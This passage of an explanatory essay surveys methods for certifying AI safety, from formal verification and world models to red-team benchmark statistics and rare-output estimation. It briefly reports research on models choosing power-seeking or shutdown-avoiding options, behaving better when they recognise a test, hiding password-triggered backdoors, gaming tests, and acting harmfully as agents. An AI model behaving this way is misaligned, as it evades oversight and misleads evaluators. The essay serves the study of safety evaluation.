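RSS is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion for two cars, its specification is that they never collide, and its verifier is a theorem prover. For a more general AI, the verifier could let an output through only with a proof that it meets the specification, so nobody would have to understand the AI.

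The obvious difficulty is building the world model. A car's motion follows a few equations, but the effects of advice to a patient or a plan for an economy depend on people. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people do, and require the verifier to check all of them, as RSS allows the front car any braking up to 8 m/s². *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may be vague as long as the truth always lies within what it allows.

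If the model could be wrong, the guarantee weakens in a calculable way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that is safe for n steps according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ten steps a second and ε of one in a million, this is 96.5% for one hour. To keep the possible probability of failure below one in ten million per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in a trillion. Evidence for that number would have to come from outside the proof.

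### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not guarantee a successful landing or even rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

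Certification is much harder in biology. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to prove that a DNA synthesis machine produces nothing harmful. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

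Supporters reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them open to inspection. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false. Supporters also propose narrower specifications. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could reject every sequence that resembles a known pathogen. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it wouldn't stop unknown pathogens.

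Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough to model well. This doesn't seem to follow. A planner needs to find only one course of action that works, and can correct it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every action the AI might propose, including ones nobody has tried.

Human psychology is the hardest case. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of it. A model that allows people to react to a message in any way is sound, but the verifier can't use it to prove that any message is safe. If the model excludes some reactions, somebody has to justify excluding them. Driving has the same problem, since a model in which any pedestrian may step out at any moment would force cars to crawl past every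 pavement.

A runtime monitor could compare the world with the model and switch to a fallback when they differ. This would be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on premises and the monitor checks whether they still hold. Another critic, commenting on the same essay, approves of monitoring but unfairly says that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But a monitor helps only if it detects the difference while the fallback can still prevent harm, which is possible when a car meets an unexpected gap but not once a pathogen has been released.

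### What became of the programme

The British research agency ARIA has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. The programme's original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers.

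ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that a hypothesis behind the original plan was that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that progress had falsified it.

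In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which Ammann now directs, instead builds open-source tools for AI agents that write models and proofs. In its work on physical systems, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This work is useful preparation, but it is still far from a safety guarantee for a general AI.

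The programme has moved to cybersecurity, where the critics' main objection is weakest. This is because software runs in an environment that people built and can describe exactly, as long as the hardware works.

### When AI writes the proofs

A user can require a proof with each program a model writes, instead of certifying the model. A small checker then verifies the proof, as with the checkable proofs for neural networks, so nobody has to trust the model.

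The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which researchers trained a network to add numbers and used an automated method to extract a Python program from it. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data, so they did not have to assume that the network generalizes. This approach works when a short program can do the network's job. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs will match machine learning at what it does best, such as recognising a pedestrian.

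Until recently, the main obstacle was the labor that proofs required. People wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 10,000 lines of code. The effort was worthwhile, since seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter, but few projects had the resources to do the same. AI has also widened the gap between the time needed to write code and the time needed to prove it correct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proving that much code correct by hand would take 40 to 48 person-years at seL4's rate.

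Cheap AI-written proofs can close this gap, because the AI does the searching and a wrong attempt uses up only computing time. They also give developers a better training signal than tests because, as Dalrymple points out, a model can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, while a proof has to cover every case. By mid-2026, ARIA was asking funding applicants to name the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone could now verify, and inviting other teams to attack the results.

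The remaining work is to write the specification. Suppose a user specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof is very short. The user also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such omissions are easy to see in a specification for sorting but much harder to find in one for a bank or a power grid. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and is funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

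Some requirements may be impossible to specify usefully. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that one could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone would specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database elsewhere on the internet. A program that contacts nothing meets that requirement, but almost no useful program can be proved to meet it, because the proof would need a description of all the other software the program might affect.

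### Why some safe programs will always fail the check

Even with a perfect specification and unlimited computing power, no checker can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for programs in any general-purpose language with no limit on their running time. A rulebook is a finite set of rules under which every approval comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The result holds even if safety only means never performing one forbidden operation.

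The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the rulebook, searches for valid evidence of its own safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook could certify this program, the program would find the evidence and perform the operation, so a sound rulebook can never certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the rulebook cannot certify it. Adding a rule for this program doesn't help, because the same construction produces another such program for the enlarged rulebook.

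A less artificial example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying this program would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. Testing could not replace the proof, because no such number exists below 4 × 10^18.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit on some programs. If only the program's memory is limited, checking can again take exponential time, because a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2^m states.

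These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but a user doesn't need one. A checker only has to reject every unsafe program and approve the programs the user needs, even if it also rejects some safe programs that nobody needs. Linux already works this way for eBPF programs, which are small programs that extend its core. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

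How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on the checker and the requirement. Pérez-Acle tried all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. For the requirement that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, they settled only 42.6% of the cases whose answer was known. These programs are tiny, and the percentages would be different for the ones people use.

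In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provably safe systems, argues that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software if they design their software for verification. If an AI agent's program fails the check, the agent can try a version with simpler loops or an explicit time limit. This takes more computing time and may make the finished program slower, but the user does not have to accept an unproved program.

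## What can be certified about a language model

A user can require a proof with each program that a language model writes. But most of what these models produce is ordinary text, and nobody has a specification for harmless text or an agreed distribution of prompts. A proof about the whole model would need the specification, and a statistical certificate would need both.

### Counting harm without a definition of it

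Evaluators replace "harmful answer" with something they can measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses three stand-ins for how readily Anthropic's models explain how to make dangerous substances: the probability that the model gives one fixed sentence of instructions, the probability of a revealing keyword at the right place in that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. The first measure misses the same instructions in a different word order. The keyword may appear in an answer that only warns the reader.

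*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a harm rate depends on the judge as well as the model, because a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate in the same model. A certified rate therefore holds only for the scoring rule used to measure it.

Prompts come from ordinary users, from people who want help with a crime and from attackers who disguise their requests, and nobody knows the proportions. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is expected because the collections imitate attackers, not ordinary users. It is hard to check how well they imitate attackers because Kaur knows of no large public collection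 of real attacks. Without an assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts in use, a test that finds no harmful responses does not establish any limit on the harm rate in use.

### Proofs about small language classifiers

A proof covering every prompt would not require a distribution, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such a proof is feasible only if the allowed prompts have a compact description, such as a pattern that each must fit.

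They also propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states that older methods can analyse. Their construction covers transformers with one layer and requires running the model on every pair of strings up to a chosen length, joined together. The computation needed is therefore exponential again, with about 10^20 runs for a vocabulary of 100,000 even when strings are limited to two words.

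Verifiers that use the weights do better, but on much smaller networks. In safeNLP, the text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues used, the classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence as input and has 128 hidden units, fewer than half as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. The proof covers a region of these numbers, so it does not apply to a reworded sentence if the language model gives that sentence numbers outside the region.

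Other verifiers start earlier, from the vectors that represent individual words, and follow them through a whole transformer. The main obstacle is attention, the step that calculates how much each word should draw on each of the others. It does this by multiplying numbers computed from the two words. When both numbers can vary, a verifier has to bound their product, which is harder than bounding a weighted sum.

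Suppose two numbers a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most a, and it is also at most b. An older method always uses the first limit, so at a = 1 and b = 0 it allows a product of 1 when the true product is 0. Using the smaller of the two limits would be tighter, but it introduces a bend like that of a ReLU:

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this connection to apply methods developed for ReLU networks. Any weighted average of a and b is a valid linear bound, so the paper's tool adjusts the weights for every product until the proof succeeds or the steps run out.

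They tested the tool on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, the tool searched for the greatest distance a single word's vector could move without changing the label. On the six-layer models, it certified distances up to 3.6 times those of the older method. The average task took 11 to 16 minutes, compared with 8 to 11 seconds for the older method.

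Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. A proof about that region can cover infinitely many vectors and still apply to almost no sentences a person could write, other than the original.

A verifier could cover listed substitutions instead, such as the synonyms of each word. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that this is easy for one attention head, the unit that performs a single attention step. The head's output, measured along one direction, is a weighted average of values v, one per word, with weights proportional to e^s, where s is the word's attention score. This average can reach a level λ only if

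Σ e^s · (v − λ) ≥ 0

for some choice of words. Once the word doing the attending is fixed, each term depends on only one other word, so the verifier can pick the worst substitute for each word separately. For a 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word, there are 10^20 sentences, but the verifier needs only about 1,900 scores.

This does not extend to a whole model. From the second layer on, each word's vector already depends on the words before it, so the terms no longer vary separately. Ataei also proves that the problem is NP-hard even for a single head with two words if both vectors can vary within boxes. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, Ataei's approximate certificates for small changes to the vectors were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN. But each certificate bounds the contribution of only one of the model's 144 heads, not the model's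 output.

### Shorter proofs from an explanation of the network

A verifier normally treats the weights as numbers with no known structure. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their answers, and a proof that uses this knowledge may need far fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all and check what a shorter proof misses.

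Each network has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs:

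| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | 2 to 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on attention being a form of averaging. If the network is right on certain simplified inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The verifier assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of trying each order. For lists of ten numbers, trying every input would take about 10^18 runs, while the work in the second proof grows only about sixfold. Using this explanation therefore keeps the work from growing exponentially with the length of the input.

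The even shorter proofs rely more heavily on the explanation. Since small numbers receive little attention, the verifier checks only the worst case among them. If that case produces an error, the proof counts every input in the group as an error, although the network may get most of them right. The proven accuracy therefore falls to 70%, while the real accuracy stays at 99.92%.

An incomplete explanation can make these proofs weaker but not unsound, because the verifier assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. This assumption can weaken a proof greatly when there are many parts. Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices that the network multiplies together, and each simplification introduced a small error. Assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude above the true error, so the proof established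 nothing. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

For this task, testing would support a higher accuracy claim than any of the short proofs. A network with the average accuracy would get about 9,992 of 10,000 random inputs right, which supports a claim of at least 98.7% accuracy with 95% confidence. The proof for simplified inputs needs no confidence level, but it allows failure on 4.7% of inputs, far too many for a claim about rare failures.

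The method has since worked on slightly harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that others have proved useful limits for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. It says the main obstacle to handling larger models is the work of writing each proof by hand, and suggests building proofs from crosscoders, tools that break a network's activity into features shared between layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests that compact proofs can also be used to judge explanations, since more faithful explanations give tighter limits. That may be the more practical use for now, because nobody has an explanation of a large language model detailed enough to produce a proof.

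### What a clean benchmark establishes

Developers therefore rely mostly on tests. Kaur calculates how far a test without a single harmful answer should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, which is too high, or that it is p/2, which is acceptable. If n prompts are independent and none produces harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

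[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

The 520 prompts of AdvBench reduce these odds almost 14-fold at a harm rate of 1%, but by less than a quarter at 0.1%.

A separate measure is the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with harm rate p passes every test. This is (1 − p)^n, the same quantity as in the rule of three. Kaur's figures for both measures are:

| What a clean test achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
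|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Reduces the odds 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Reduces the odds 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Seven of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to reliably detect harms that occur in 1% of answers. None is large enough to do so for harms that occur in 0.1% of answers. A model that gives harmful answers at that rate has a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench.

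If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no harmful answers cannot halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2 once p falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other evidence. Comparing p with zero instead of p/2 would lower the threshold to 0.7 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is a choice, and a million would lower the threshold tenfold. But a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce 14,000 harmful answers daily at a rate of 1.4 in 100,000, and 1,400 at a rate ten times lower.

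All these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations of the same request. If prompts come in families of m whose results have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, which is no longer enough to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%.

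A safety claim also needs to give the share of individual responses that are harmful, because users receive single responses. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, and that the report did not give the number of harmful ones.

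Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against models with a dangerous tendency and in 10% of those against acceptable models. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the dangerous tendency by nine. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because each attempt builds on the previous ones.

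The 90% has to come from campaigns against a reference model known to have the tendency, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a figure. The evaluator also has to assume that attacks would succeed as often against the tested model as they did against the reference model. If the tested model recognises the campaign as a test and behaves better, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than it seems.

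### Forecasting the worst prompt from the ten worst so far

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful, so two prompts that both produced a refusal look the same, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability that each prompt leads to the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

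Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically succeeds once in 10^6 attempts and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would succeed about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, after a transformation that turns this pattern into a line. Statistical theory predicts such a line for the extremes of many distributions, but not all.

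The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results. The tested method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

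When the researchers forecast how many prompts would succeed reliably, their errors were smaller, at about a factor of six or seven. In another test, they forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, under different instructions from developers. When none of the tested instructions had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

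A developer could use such a forecast as an early warning, but a method that is typically wrong by a factor of 50 cannot certify a low failure rate. It also relies on two kinds of generalization. First, the prompts the model receives in use must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may fail because attackers adapt to the model. Second, the line fitted through the ten worst test prompts must also hold for worse prompts. If somebody has trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a password, testing it on ordinary prompts will not reveal this, even in the ten worst cases.

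The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but in a related experiment they found that it tends to overestimate the risk, more so for longer forecasts.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, wants to check how a network will behave in unforeseen situations by understanding its internals. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations rather than verbal ones. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would not grow uncontrollably as small errors combine, but they would not be proofs.

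In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two ways of making such estimates on small transformers with a formally specified input distribution. They estimated how often a model would output a particular next token when this was too rare to observe by random sampling.

Their first method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for having searched. The second, activation extrapolation, records the model's scores for possible next tokens on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often the rare token would score highest. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and importance sampling gave the best. Importance sampling assumes that the search finds the inputs responsible for most of the probability. Activation extrapolation assumes that the fitted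 distribution remains accurate far from the data, as RoMA assumes of its normal curve.

Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would need new methods, and several have since appeared. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Like the subset simulation used for traffic, it splits the rare event into a series of more common steps, but it works with the model's internal activity. Its estimates therefore also depend on whether the activity it samples resembles what real prompts produce. The paper also proposes a new way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real failure and overestimates waste an auditor's time.

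Other methods fix the prompt and look for rare answers to it. If a harmful answer has probability μ, a tester needs about 1/μ ordinary samples to see one. An ideal guide would tell the tester after each word how likely the answer is to end in harm, so that sampling could concentrate on the dangerous beginnings. Before the first word, that likelihood is μ itself, so computing the ideal guide already means solving the original problem, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. The paper instead uses a guide that does not have to rank every possible answer correctly.

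In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to guide sampling. Their method starts many answers at once and regularly shifts computation from harmless-looking beginnings to risky ones, which it copies. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. In tests on safety-related tasks with small and large models, the method was more efficient and more reliable than ordinary sampling and required no additional training.

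A poor guide makes these methods less efficient and can make them miss a failure. If harmful answers begin in a way that looks harmless, the method searches among other answers instead. Estimates for single prompts also do not establish which prompts people will send.

### From tested situations to untested ones

Language models increasingly work as agents, with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions for carrying out long tasks. Many safety tests still describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. One asks it to imagine being a babysitter and to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, identify two assumptions that such tests need if their results are to show that a model is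 safe in use:

- Scaffold-generalization: the model's answers to descriptions match what it does in real situations as an agent.
- Situation-generalization: its behaviour in some real situations is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the others that matter.

Most of the paper concerns the first assumption. An agent reads long streams of emails, files and messages in which nobody points out the moral issue, and it builds its own actions from small steps instead of choosing from a list. In several studies the paper cites, models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out when acting as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. Developers can partly answer the objection by testing the agent itself, but other companies may later put the same model into a different scaffold.

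Better tests of this kind would still rely on the second assumption, as nearly every evaluation of an AI system does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue against this assumption. They argue that a claim that a model is safe covers every realistic use in which it could do harm, which includes nearly every use of a general-purpose agent. They add that a few serious lapses are enough to make the claim false, so good behaviour in most situations does not establish it.

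Engineers can tell from a few tests that a car is safe to drive because it behaves similarly in most other situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody is entitled to assume the same of a system with behaviour as complex as an AI agent's, and that predicting such a system takes extensive evidence from a wide variety of situations. They conclude that the evidence available today does not justify the generalizations that a broad claim of safety would need.

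A few tests are enough to certify a car's brakes because physics connects a test at one speed to stops at other speeds. They are not enough for driving software, which needs hundreds of millions of miles of evidence even for a statistical claim. Testing a few cases is enough when a theory connects them to the untested ones, but nobody has such a theory for language models.

However, the conclusion seems too strong for common kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made forecasts from replayed conversations, which are direct evidence that behaviour in one set of situations can predict behaviour in another, at least when both come from similar users a few months apart. But such forecasts miss very rare failures and cannot include uses that people have not yet thought of. The objection still applies in those cases, and a developer who wants to claim that the model is safe has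 to justify situation-generalization with something other than test results.
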